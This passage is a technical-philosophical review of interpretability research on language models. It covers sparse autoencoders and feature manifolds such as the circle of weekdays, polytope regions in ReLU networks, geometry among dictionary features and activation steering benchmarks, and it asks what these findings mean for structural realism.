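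A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, k. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because a single angle fixes a position on it, but embedding dimension 2, because it needs a plane to lie in. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a manifold if one fixed set of at most k dictionary directions can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error.

Their theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If k of these directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, μ < 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is at most λ, then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error of the order of λ. The condition on μ comes from sparse recovery theory and keeps the total activity of directions outside these k to the order of λ, so dropping them adds little error. For a circle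 (k = 2), μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For k = 3, the limit is 78.5 degrees.

The theorem assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also uses an idealised decoder that allows negative amounts, whereas an ordinary SAE's activities cannot be negative. With non-negative amounts, two directions cover only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

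### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can also represent a manifold without capturing it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which the circle of days illustrates:

- In compact capture, a few directions work as coordinate axes. They are all in use for every day, and only the amounts change.
- In shattering, every day has its own direction, and only one of them is active at a time.
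- In dilution, several directions are active for each day, and neighbouring days share some of them. The whole set is much larger than the plane requires.

Optimising for sparsity favours shattering, because one active direction per input is sparser than two or three. The three-entry dictionary for the four cities shattered "capital" in the same way.

A shattered manifold's geometry is also hard to see in the feature activities. If each day of the week has its own feature, the list of activities for Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and any two days are √2 apart, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Thursday is. Only the angles between the dictionary directions still contain the calendar order. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the days and the colours from a few SAE features each, they similarly found that the activities alone showed the continuous shape less faithfully than a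 projection onto the space that the features' directions span.

If the circle is continuous, it has no natural number of pieces. With n equally spaced directions and one active at a time, the worst error is sin(π/n), which is 0.43 for 7 directions, 0.22 for 14 and 0.11 for 28. A larger SAE can always lower its error by dividing a known circle more finely instead of learning something new, so the number of dictionary features is a poor guide to how many concepts a layer represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how manifolds affect the way SAEs improve as their dictionaries grow.

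### What SAEs do in practice

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the three regimes on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They used eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed the resulting 48 instances in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four instances, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 directions, allowing between 3 and 25 directions to be active at once.

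The capture score measured how well a few directions selected for each shape could, on their own, rebuild the shape's known contribution. The SAEs shattered the shapes when very few directions were active, captured them compactly when more were active, and diluted them when there were more still. Capture was best at a budget of about four directions.

The test was easier than a real network in one respect, because the space had enough dimensions for all the shapes. The shapes have embedding dimensions from 1 to 4, and the 48 instances add up to 126 if a line segment counts as 1. By the paper's definition, superposition begins when this total exceeds the dimension of the space, which is 128. The subspaces still interfered because they were not at right angles.

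The second test used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To find manifolds, they used prompts that varied mainly one concept, such as temperature, a person's age or a colour's hex code.

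None of the architectures achieved compact capture. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded each manifold's embedding dimension, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The evidence for dilution is less certain here than in the artificial case, because nobody knows what each manifold contributes to Llama's activations, and some of the extra directions may represent other things that vary with the prompts.

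Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example of how dilution affects the labels of individual features. One curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE features that reconstruct the curve have automatically generated labels such as words related to absorption, names beginning with "Sor-" and boundaries between XML tags. Many of the labels refer to words containing "or", but none refers to rhyme.

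### Finding the features that belong together

If a manifold's features are scattered through the dictionary, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. The angles between features are not a reliable guide, because two directions that span the plane of a circle can be at right angles, with a cosine of 0, the same as for unrelated features. When a circle of days is split into one feature per day, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90.

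Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which features are active together. Simple counts can mislead, because two features may occur together only through a third, or because both are active on almost everything. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

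where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when features i and j are independent given all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Compact capture produces positive couplings, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces both. The method groups features by the strength of the couplings, whatever their sign.

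Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising method with alternatives by taking the three best features each for colours, days and temperature, and calculating five measures of similarity among the nine. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability that features are active together separated the three concepts most clearly. The angles between directions and the correlation between activation sizes did not separate them. Nine features are a small sample, though, and Engels and colleagues had found the circles of days using angles, so angles work in some dictionaries. When applied to one whole SAE, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without supervision, and found a new manifold for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of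 things.

Whether two features belong to the same manifold depends more on which inputs activate them than on the angle between them. This affects which relations among features a structuralist should care about.

### Why do the circles arise?

The most developed explanation of this geometry is based on the statistics of training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often the names of two months occur together depends only on the interval between the months. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word-embedding models and report that their predictions match large language models.

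A simplified version for the days shows how the circle arises. Suppose that the similarity of days j and k, i.e. their entry in the Gram matrix, is a number c(j − k) that depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Multiplying the matrix by the list of cosines gives

Σₖ c(j − k) cos(2πk/7) = λ cos(2πj/7), with λ = Σₘ c(m) cos(2πm/7).

The sines satisfy the same equation with the same λ, so the cosines and sines are a pair of principal components with equal variance. Together they place the days on a circle. If the similarity is 1 for a day with itself and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for days one, two and three apart, this circle accounts for about 72% of the variance among the days.

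A structuralist will like this explanation because it needs only Monday's relations to other words, not facts about Monday by itself. When Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences in which two months occur together, the circle persisted at moderate embedding dimensions. They explain this by an underlying variable that also affects the other statistics. Words about the weather, for example, could still link neighbouring months.

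The explanation also implies that a model could have a circle and never use it. This may happen in Llama. Feucht and colleagues at Goodfire found that it answers questions about days and months with ordinary base-10 addition. Goodfire (2026) describes the mechanism as a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers, so the calculation does use circles, though perhaps not the circle of days.

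The evidence for curved geometry doesn't depend on Goodfire, because other groups have found manifolds too. Alexander Modell and colleagues (2025) gave a formal account of representation manifolds and, according to *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models*, recovered the days of the week and a two-dimensional manifold of colour names. At Anthropic, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a counting task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Goodfire cites for a smooth curve that represents characters in a line of text. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared rival shapes for time-related concepts in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They found circles, lines and clusters, so not every concept has the same kind of shape.

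### Feature fields

A feature can be a whole function rather than a single number. For example, a model that is unsure which day it is may represent a function that gives each day a probability. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call such a function over a space of possibilities a feature field. Their linear field probe has a direction for every point of the space, instead of the single direction of an ordinary linear probe, and so places the space inside activation space. They prove that the geometry of this placement determines exactly which functions a linear readout can represent.

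Suppose the probe for day k has the direction (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Its output for an activation x is the dot product of x with that direction, which always has the form A cos(2πk/7 − φ) as a function of k. This function rises to one peak and falls again over the course of the week, so no activation in this plane can represent a function that is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day. To represent that function as well as the cosines, the seven directions would have to span more than two dimensions.

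Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied the idea to Llama 3.2. They trained probes to tell apart normal distributions with means from 300 to 700. A probe for one mean also worked for nearby means, and its performance fell with distance at the same rate as the entries of the Gram matrix. The paper shares several authors with Bhalla's, so it is not independent support for that work.

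Feature fields extend the earlier result that the Gram matrix fixes the value, on every input, of every direction built from the data. Each point still has a direction, but the geometry of the whole set determines what the directions can represent together.

### A ring or seven points?

In the idealised circle, the space between Monday and Tuesday might represent something such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", and the activations moved a little towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

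Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, disagree. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved the activation for a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Of the variation with the hour, 99.8% was outside the plane of the ring.

Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the two days straight towards the centre of the ring, rather than around it towards the other day. Activations from ordinary web text were widely scattered, mostly because some contexts shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this common shift, seven clusters remained.

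They also measured how strongly a small change to an early activation affects a late layer. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, and the seven regions of low sensitivity extended outwards like spokes. They offer this as evidence of seven discrete states, with some reservations. The names of the weekdays contribute much of the pattern, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations that occur in practice. Days are also discrete to begin with, and the experiment did not include colours or temperatures, which vary continuously.

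For the days of the week, this result partly revives the view that features are single directions, which manifolds were supposed to replace. Each spoke is a direction from the centre of the ring that represents one day, and distance along it indicates how definite the day is. This is close to what researchers first hoped to find with SAEs. But the seven directions overlap heavily because they share a plane, and their angles still follow the order of the days.

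The result also raises the question of whether "manifold" is the right word. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that a mathematical manifold looks like flat space near every point. A circle meets this condition, and seven separate points meet it only as a zero-dimensional manifold. A branching tree, the shape Bhalla and colleagues assign to geography, fails it at every fork. They concede in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that its accuracy remains an open problem.

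### Does this favour ontic structural realism?

None of these papers argues for ontic structural realism, but the last sentence of Bhalla's paper comes close to its language. It describes a geometry in which "meaning is encoded not in single atoms, but in the structure they collectively induce". One could go on to argue that if only the arrangement of directions has meaning, then there is only structure and there are no individual features.

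A manifold can itself be an individual feature, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the additive model, each manifold has its own subspace and shape, and one can count the manifolds, name them and ask which are active on a given input. Bhalla and colleagues say that researchers should treat "geometric objects" as the basic units. A plain realist could accept all their evidence and replace a catalogue of directions with a catalogue of manifolds.

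Feature manifolds still involve directions. Every point on the circle of days has the form u cos θ + v sin θ, where u and v are two directions at right angles, and removing them would remove the circle. But no particular pair is special, because one can rotate u and v together within the plane, shift the angles by the same amount, and describe the same circle. The plane is therefore a definite part of the representation, but the choice of axes within it is a matter of notation. The block-sparse featurizer, a newer tool from Goodfire, likewise takes as its unit the subspace spanned by a block of directions.

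The evidence better supports moderate ontic structural realism, which keeps the objects. A point on the circle seems to stand for Wednesday because of its position relative to the other days and its links to inputs and outputs. If the days formed a perfect heptagon, distances alone would not distinguish them, because rotating it by one step would move every day onto the next without changing any distance. The days would be only weakly discernible, like Black's two spheres. In Llama, the gaps between neighbouring days vary from 44 to 60 degrees, so the actual distances may be enough to distinguish them.

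Counting manifolds also depends on relations. Suppose a model represents days on one circle and months on another, in a separate plane. Adding each point on one circle to each point on the other produces a torus. The shape alone doesn't determine whether this is one two-dimensional feature or two circles. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, days and months are two features if they are statistically independent in the text, and may be only one if they are not. The same geometry could therefore contain one feature or two, depending on how often its points occur. Someone who holds that individual objects are constructs can use this as evidence. A plain realist can answer that the frequencies are facts too, and that they determine the number of features without any choice by the researcher.

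If Gupta and colleagues are right about the days of the week, the seven states and the distances between them would be real features of the representation, but the manifold would only be a curve that researchers drew through them. An ontic structural realist who cares about relations among the days could accept this, because relations among seven points don't require a continuous curve. But it doesn't help an eliminativist, because the seven states look more like individuals than the points of a smooth ring did.

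## What do polytopes and the arrangement of dictionary features add?

The seven spokes for the days of the week are regions of activation space that Gupta and colleagues located by measuring the effects of small changes. In a ReLU network, the weights themselves divide the space into regions with exact boundaries, called polytopes. Anyone who has the weights can compute these polytopes without training an SAE, so they offer a structuralist a kind of structure that doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. Other researchers have started from the dictionary and looked for patterns among its features, such as parallelograms, clusters and hierarchies.

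### Two units, four regions

A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its weighted inputs and a constant add up to more than zero. The inputs for which the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary. The unit is on at one side of it and off at the other. For example, an invented network could pass two numbers, x and y, to two units:

u = ReLU(x − y) and v = ReLU(x + y − 2).

If the network's output is u + 2v, the lines x = y and x + y = 2 divide the plane into four regions:

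| Region | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 2 | neither | 0 |
| x > y and x + y ≤ 2 | u | x − y |
| x ≤ y and x + y > 2 | v | 2x + 2y − 4 |
| x > y and x + y > 2 | both | 3x + y − 4 |

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs to a ReLU network that produce the same on/off pattern of its units form a convex polytope, and that the output within each polytope is an affine function of the inputs, i.e. a weighted sum plus a constant. N ReLU units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns. Later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones. Polytopes can also be defined on a hidden layer's activations, so every layer has its own polytopes, which depend on the weights after it.

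Similarity geometry does not determine these regions. Changing the constant in v from −2 to −4 moves a boundary but leaves all distances among the inputs unchanged. Polytopes therefore belong with the causal relations, and like them stay the same when a layer is stretched if the next layer's weights compensate.

The network's function doesn't quite determine them either. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every number x, so the function is a single straight line, but the on/off pattern of its two ReLUs changes at zero. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines a region as the largest connected set on which the function is linear. By that definition this function has one region, although its on/off pattern gives two.

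### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed regions as the basic unit for describing networks. They objected that many directions respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 reacts to both dog noses and metal poles. They also objected that a direction's effect can change with the vector's length. In the example above, the input (1, 0) turns on only u, but the input (3, 0) turns on both units. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

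"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. Two polytopes that share a face usually differ in the state of only one unit, so their maps tend to be similar. The density of polytope boundaries between two activations is measured by the number of units whose state differs between them, divided by the distance between them.

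In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. The difference was small, however, and although the reported p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ makes chance an unlikely explanation, it does not show whether the effect is large enough to be useful.

Black and colleagues also predicted that classifications would change where boundaries are dense. When they scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin, even along random directions. But many classifications changed when they scaled activations up into regions where boundaries were sparse. They concluded that the evidence only partly supported this prediction.

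In their remaining test, Black and colleagues compared regions with directions. They grouped on/off patterns from GPT-2 small and found groups with a single theme, such as decimal points or spans of time. Grouping the raw activations also produced mostly single-theme groups, so this test supports regions in general more than polytopes in particular. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer, which were largely about one thing each. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across the polytopes of a layer, and Black and colleagues say that their view modifies the directions view without replacing it.

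The partition also involves directions. Its boundary, x = y, is perpendicular to (1, −1), the weights that u applies everywhere. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further, arguing that models whose parts communicate through linear maps must have directions that mean the same thing in every context.

### Too many regions, and no sharp edges

The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted on/off patterns in a small transformer with ReLU units. Its 220,738 samples produced 67,313 patterns in one layer and 145,834 in the next, so a list of the second layer's polytopes would be about two-thirds as long as a list of the samples.

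Grouping polytopes shortens the list, but groups cannot be combined the way directions can. Ten directions that can each be on or off describe 1,024 combinations, whereas an activation belongs to only one group. Black and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their groups to a dictionary in which only one entry can be active. They write that they are "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

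Most language models also use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, which creates a further problem. The slope of GELU changes gradually, so no region has exactly one affine map. Black and colleagues point to earlier work that treats each unit as on with a certain probability and averages the maps accordingly. Attention also multiplies activations from different words, so the boundaries that apply to one word depend on the others. Black and colleagues left open how to handle this dependence.

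*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also describes activations by region, but without the exact boundaries of polytopes. It fits up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten dimensions of variation around it. Rotating a cloud's ten axes does not change the fit, for the same reason that rotating activations does not change their Gram matrix. The unit of description is therefore the cloud's subspace, not any single axis. The method also works with smooth activation functions, because it uses only the positions of the activations.

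The drawback of this convenience is that the researchers choose the number of regions. When they used more clouds, the clouds in Gemma mostly narrowed to particular words, while those in Llama mostly still covered broad topics. Themes such as emotions spread over several neighbouring clouds, so regions do not match concepts one to one.

Ma and Wolfinger instead kept regions defined by the weights. In its last layer, a language model gives each possible next word the score w·z + b, where z is the final activation and w and b belong to that word. Choosing the highest score is the same as choosing the word with the smallest value of

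‖z − w/2‖² − (b + ‖w‖²/4) = ‖z‖² − (w·z + b),

because ‖z‖² is the same for every word. Each word therefore has a centre, w/2, and a flat-sided cell of activations for which the model would predict it. At earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger label an activation with the word that the model would predict if that position attended only to itself from then on. They treat attention to other words as a jump between regions.

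For smooth functions, they use a piecewise linear approximation that is accurate on a chosen dataset. The resulting regions no longer depend only on the weights, since a finer approximation would divide the space differently. The labels are also predictions of the next word, and an activation may represent something else.

### Parallelograms among features

Superposition explains how a layer can hold more features than it has units, but not why the feature direction for Tuesday should lie between those for Monday and Wednesday. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, concludes that the positions of feature directions contain information that superposition leaves out. One can reconstruct the activations from a matrix of these directions, but one can also do so from the network's weights, and Mendel counts neither the matrix nor the weights as an explanation.

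In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such information at several scales. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. The four cities also form a parallelogram, because Paris − Lyon and Rome − Turin both equal (3, 4), the step from a non-capital to a capital. If we add a third unit that counts the letters in each name, the steps become (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1). The cities then no longer form a parallelogram, although the step from a non-capital to a capital is still (3, 4) in the first two units.

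Something similar seems to happen in Gemma 2 2B. Li and colleagues first searched for parallelograms among SAE features and "found mostly noise". They then examined the model's early activations for pairs such as Austria and Vienna, and found that the largest component of the differences mainly tracked word length. Removing such distractors with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. That method chooses the projection that best separates groups the researchers already know, so some improvement was guaranteed. Word pairs not used to fit the projection would be a better test.

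The clear parallelograms were thus in the activations, not the dictionary. Activations form parallelograms whenever two properties have their own directions and add up, so this result supports the linear representation hypothesis more than any structure beyond it. If dictionary features did form parallelograms, that would suggest the features are not basic. The features for king, queen, man and woman would then be sums of more general parts, such as "royal" and "male".

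### Do features that fire together point the same way?

At a larger scale, Li and colleagues compared the directions of features with how often they are active together. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same 256-token block across 50,000 documents. They then grouped the features by these counts, without using their directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split mainly into a group for dialogue and short messages and a group for scientific papers.

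They then tested whether features in the same group also lie together in activation space. Grouping the features by the angles between them gave a similar division, with agreement 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's group from its direction, 74 standard deviations better than when they replaced the directions with random ones. These controls rule out coincidence, but they do not show how much of the pattern comes from the model and how much from training the SAE. Training an SAE on a randomly initialized model would help to separate the two.

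This result is compatible with that of Bhalla and colleagues, who found that angles did not separate features for days, colours and temperature. The division between code and English is much coarser than the divisions between those topics, and angles can reveal a feature's broad subject without revealing which other features it works with.

Unrelated features can also have almost the same direction, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves. Suppose a network represents two features by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are only 11 degrees apart. Dot products with (0.5, 5) and (0.5, −5) read them out without interference. Such readouts need large weights, and the paper shows that the effect disappears if all the vectors involved have lengths close to 1. Inferring meaning from angles therefore relies on an assumption about how the network reads its features.

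Li and colleagues also examined the overall shape of the cloud of feature directions, which they compared to a "fractal cucumber". The variance along its successive principal components falls off roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. At layer 12 the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth component has about 11% of the variance of the first, compared with about a third in early and late layers.

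Li and colleagues compared the features with a cloud that spreads equally in all directions, which is easy to rule out. The raw activations had a much flatter profile, so the steep decline may partly reflect how the SAE divides them up. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of these structures form.

### Hierarchies and the objectives that produce them

Many concepts fall under broader ones, as poodles fall under dogs. Standard SAE training does not impose a hierarchy, as *Tree SAE* (2026) notes, so researchers usually look for one afterwards. They call one feature the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. *Tree SAE* argues that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that is active on almost every input would count as the parent of almost every other feature.

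Sparsity can also hide a real hierarchy. Describing a poodle with "dog" and "poodle" takes two active features, so a single feature that includes both meanings is sparser. The "dog" feature then stays off for poodles, and the test doesn't detect the link. Researchers call this absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions several responses, including nested dictionaries that reduce absorption and a method that learns features and parent-child links together.

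*HiPACE* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which one parent feature replaces its children. Suppose that k children are active at once and the SAE pays a penalty λ for each active feature. Separate features for the children rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent feature costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, where α is the size of the part that each child does not share with the parent. The parent is cheaper when

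λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 would replace the children with their parent even though the network had not changed. The theorem compares only these two extremes, and a trained dictionary can mix them.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of inputs and organises them in a lattice, a hierarchy in which a concept can fall under several others, unlike in a tree. With the two-entry dictionary for the four cities, Paris falls under both "capital" and "in France". With the three-entry dictionary, no two cities share a feature. The lattice therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the activations.

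Other researchers build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) follows Park and colleagues, who reported that language models represent a category such as "dog" with a parent feature and a separate subspace in which the breeds form the corners of a polytope. (Here a polytope is a shape made by features, not a region where a network is affine.) An SAE designed around this picture will tend to produce it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, argue more generally that SAEs detect only the kinds of concept that their built-in assumptions favour.

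The right angles and polytopes may also not reflect the meanings of the concepts. Ma and Wolfinger cite work by Golechha and colleagues that found the same geometry for random, meaningless sets of concepts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and any small set of points that don't line up in a special way forms the corners of a polytope.

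Ma and Wolfinger look for hierarchy without a feature dictionary. In their definition, word A dominates word B if the centre of B's cell lies on A's side of the boundary between them. The score shows only where that centre lies, not that A's cell contains B's, as they describe it, because cells in a partition don't overlap. In the language model Phi-2, the score correctly identified 73% of hierarchical relations for animals, 88% for plants, 72% for events and 59% for cognition, compared with about 51% for a random baseline. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it exceeded 90% for animals and plants but was near or below the baseline for events and cognition.

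### Which comes first, the features or the relations?

None of these papers draws conclusions about structural realism, but their methods suit some versions of it better than others. Parallelograms, clusters and hierarchies among dictionary features all presuppose a list of features. An epistemic structural realist can accept the list as a set of posits and claim to know only how its members are related. A moderate ontic structural realist can say that a feature is whatever occupies a certain place among the others. An eliminativist has to treat the features as a temporary aid that can be discarded once the pattern is known. That is difficult if another dictionary for the same activations gives a different pattern, as it does for the four cities.

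Polytopes are more promising for an eliminativist because one can describe the whole partition, and the affine map in each part, without mentioning a feature. They also meet a requirement from a forum post. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* says that a model's true features should be recognisable from its weights without the full dataset. But one can also count polytopes and tell them apart by their on/off patterns, so a moderate structuralist can accept them as objects defined by their boundaries and neighbours. And the weights alone do not reveal that a group of polytopes is about decimal points, which Black and colleagues had to learn by running text through the network and seeing which inputs landed there.

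## What do interventions on activations show about single directions?

Researchers can change an activation and see how the output responds. When they add a single feature direction to it, a language model sometimes starts writing about the matching topic. Anyone who holds that there are no feature directions, only structure, has to explain why adding one has this effect.

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a well-known argument for taking such effects seriously. In 1983 he argued that experimenters have their best reason to believe in an entity when they can use it to produce effects in something else. His example was physicists who sprayed electrons onto a small niobium ball to change its charge. They might doubt every current theory of the electron, but they could hardly doubt that electrons exist. This view, entity realism, almost reverses structural realism, which keeps a theory's equations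 and doubts the things they describe. Hacking was writing about laboratory physics, but applied to a network, his argument would be that a direction is real if researchers can reliably use it to change the output.

### How steering works

Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. To make a model mention baseball, for example, they could proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on texts about baseball and on other texts, and record the activations at one layer.
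2. They subtract the average activation for the other texts from the average for the baseball texts, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. They give the model an unrelated instruction, such as to write a recipe, and replace the activation h at every word with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. The later layers continue from the altered activations and produce the next word, and the process repeats.

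The four-city layer illustrates the ideal case. Adding (3, 4), which is 5 times the "capital" direction, changes Lyon's activation into Paris's and Turin's into Rome's, so the displacement has the same meaning in both cases. But adding it to Paris's activation, (7, 1), gives (10, 5), which no city produces, so we can't tell from the example how later layers would respond.

With an SAE, researchers often clamp a feature instead, which means setting its activity z to a chosen value α. If they leave the other features and the reconstruction error alone, the new activation is h + (α − z)d, where d is the feature's direction. So clamping also moves the activation along a single direction, but the step size depends on how active the feature already was. For example, clamping "capital" to 5 turns the activation for Lyon into the one for Paris and leaves the activation for Paris unchanged.

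### How well do single directions work?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they steered the model's responses to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. They used half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

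| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which finetunes small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The low scores matter because Hacking's criterion requires reliable effects, though it doesn't require steering to work better than prompting. A response that gets at least one point on all three criteria has an overall score of at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of the responses steered with SAE features passed all three. For responses steered with the difference between averages, the limit is about 24%.

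A direction can also detect a concept well without steering the model well. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but barely steered the model. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick better SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. An entity realist therefore can't infer that a direction will work as a tool just because it detects a concept.

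ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can do much better if training selects it for its effects. On the earlier layer of the smaller model, it scored 0.633, close to LoRA's 0.637 and not far below prompting's 0.698. On the larger model, it scored well below prompting.

Some of the SAEs' failure came from their labels. Wu and colleagues took the labels from an automatic pipeline and acknowledge that its limitations partly explain the poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled SAE features with the tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag such as "baseball", kept up to 50 of the best matches, and clamped each feature while Gemma 2 9B responded to 20 random instructions.

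Features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed when only the score for including the concept was counted. A random sample of 100 features with the old labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues describe doing the same in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a change.

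Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure included a filter for features that seemed likely to affect the output, but steering was only modestly worse without it. This is their most important result for an entity realist, because it means that features that respond to a topic also tended to make the model write about it, even when nobody had selected them for doing so. The result seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection didn't improve steering. But Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the cleanest matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their study therefore shows only that some dictionary features are good tools.

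Neither study shows that a topic has exactly one direction. Wu and colleagues tried seven ways of finding a direction for each concept. Several of the resulting directions had some effect, and Hacking's criterion doesn't determine which of them is the feature.

### Steering along a curve

Topics are roughly either present or absent, but days of the week also have an order, which single directions handle badly. In the idealised circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre, while every day is at distance 1. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre. A straight path therefore approximates the circle well over a short move but poorly over a long one.

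In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions work better when they follow a curve than when they follow a single direction. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the average output distributions, which give the probability of each answer.

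They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one average to another, using 50 points per path and 16 prompts. They compared paths that followed the curve with a baseline of straight lines. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day.

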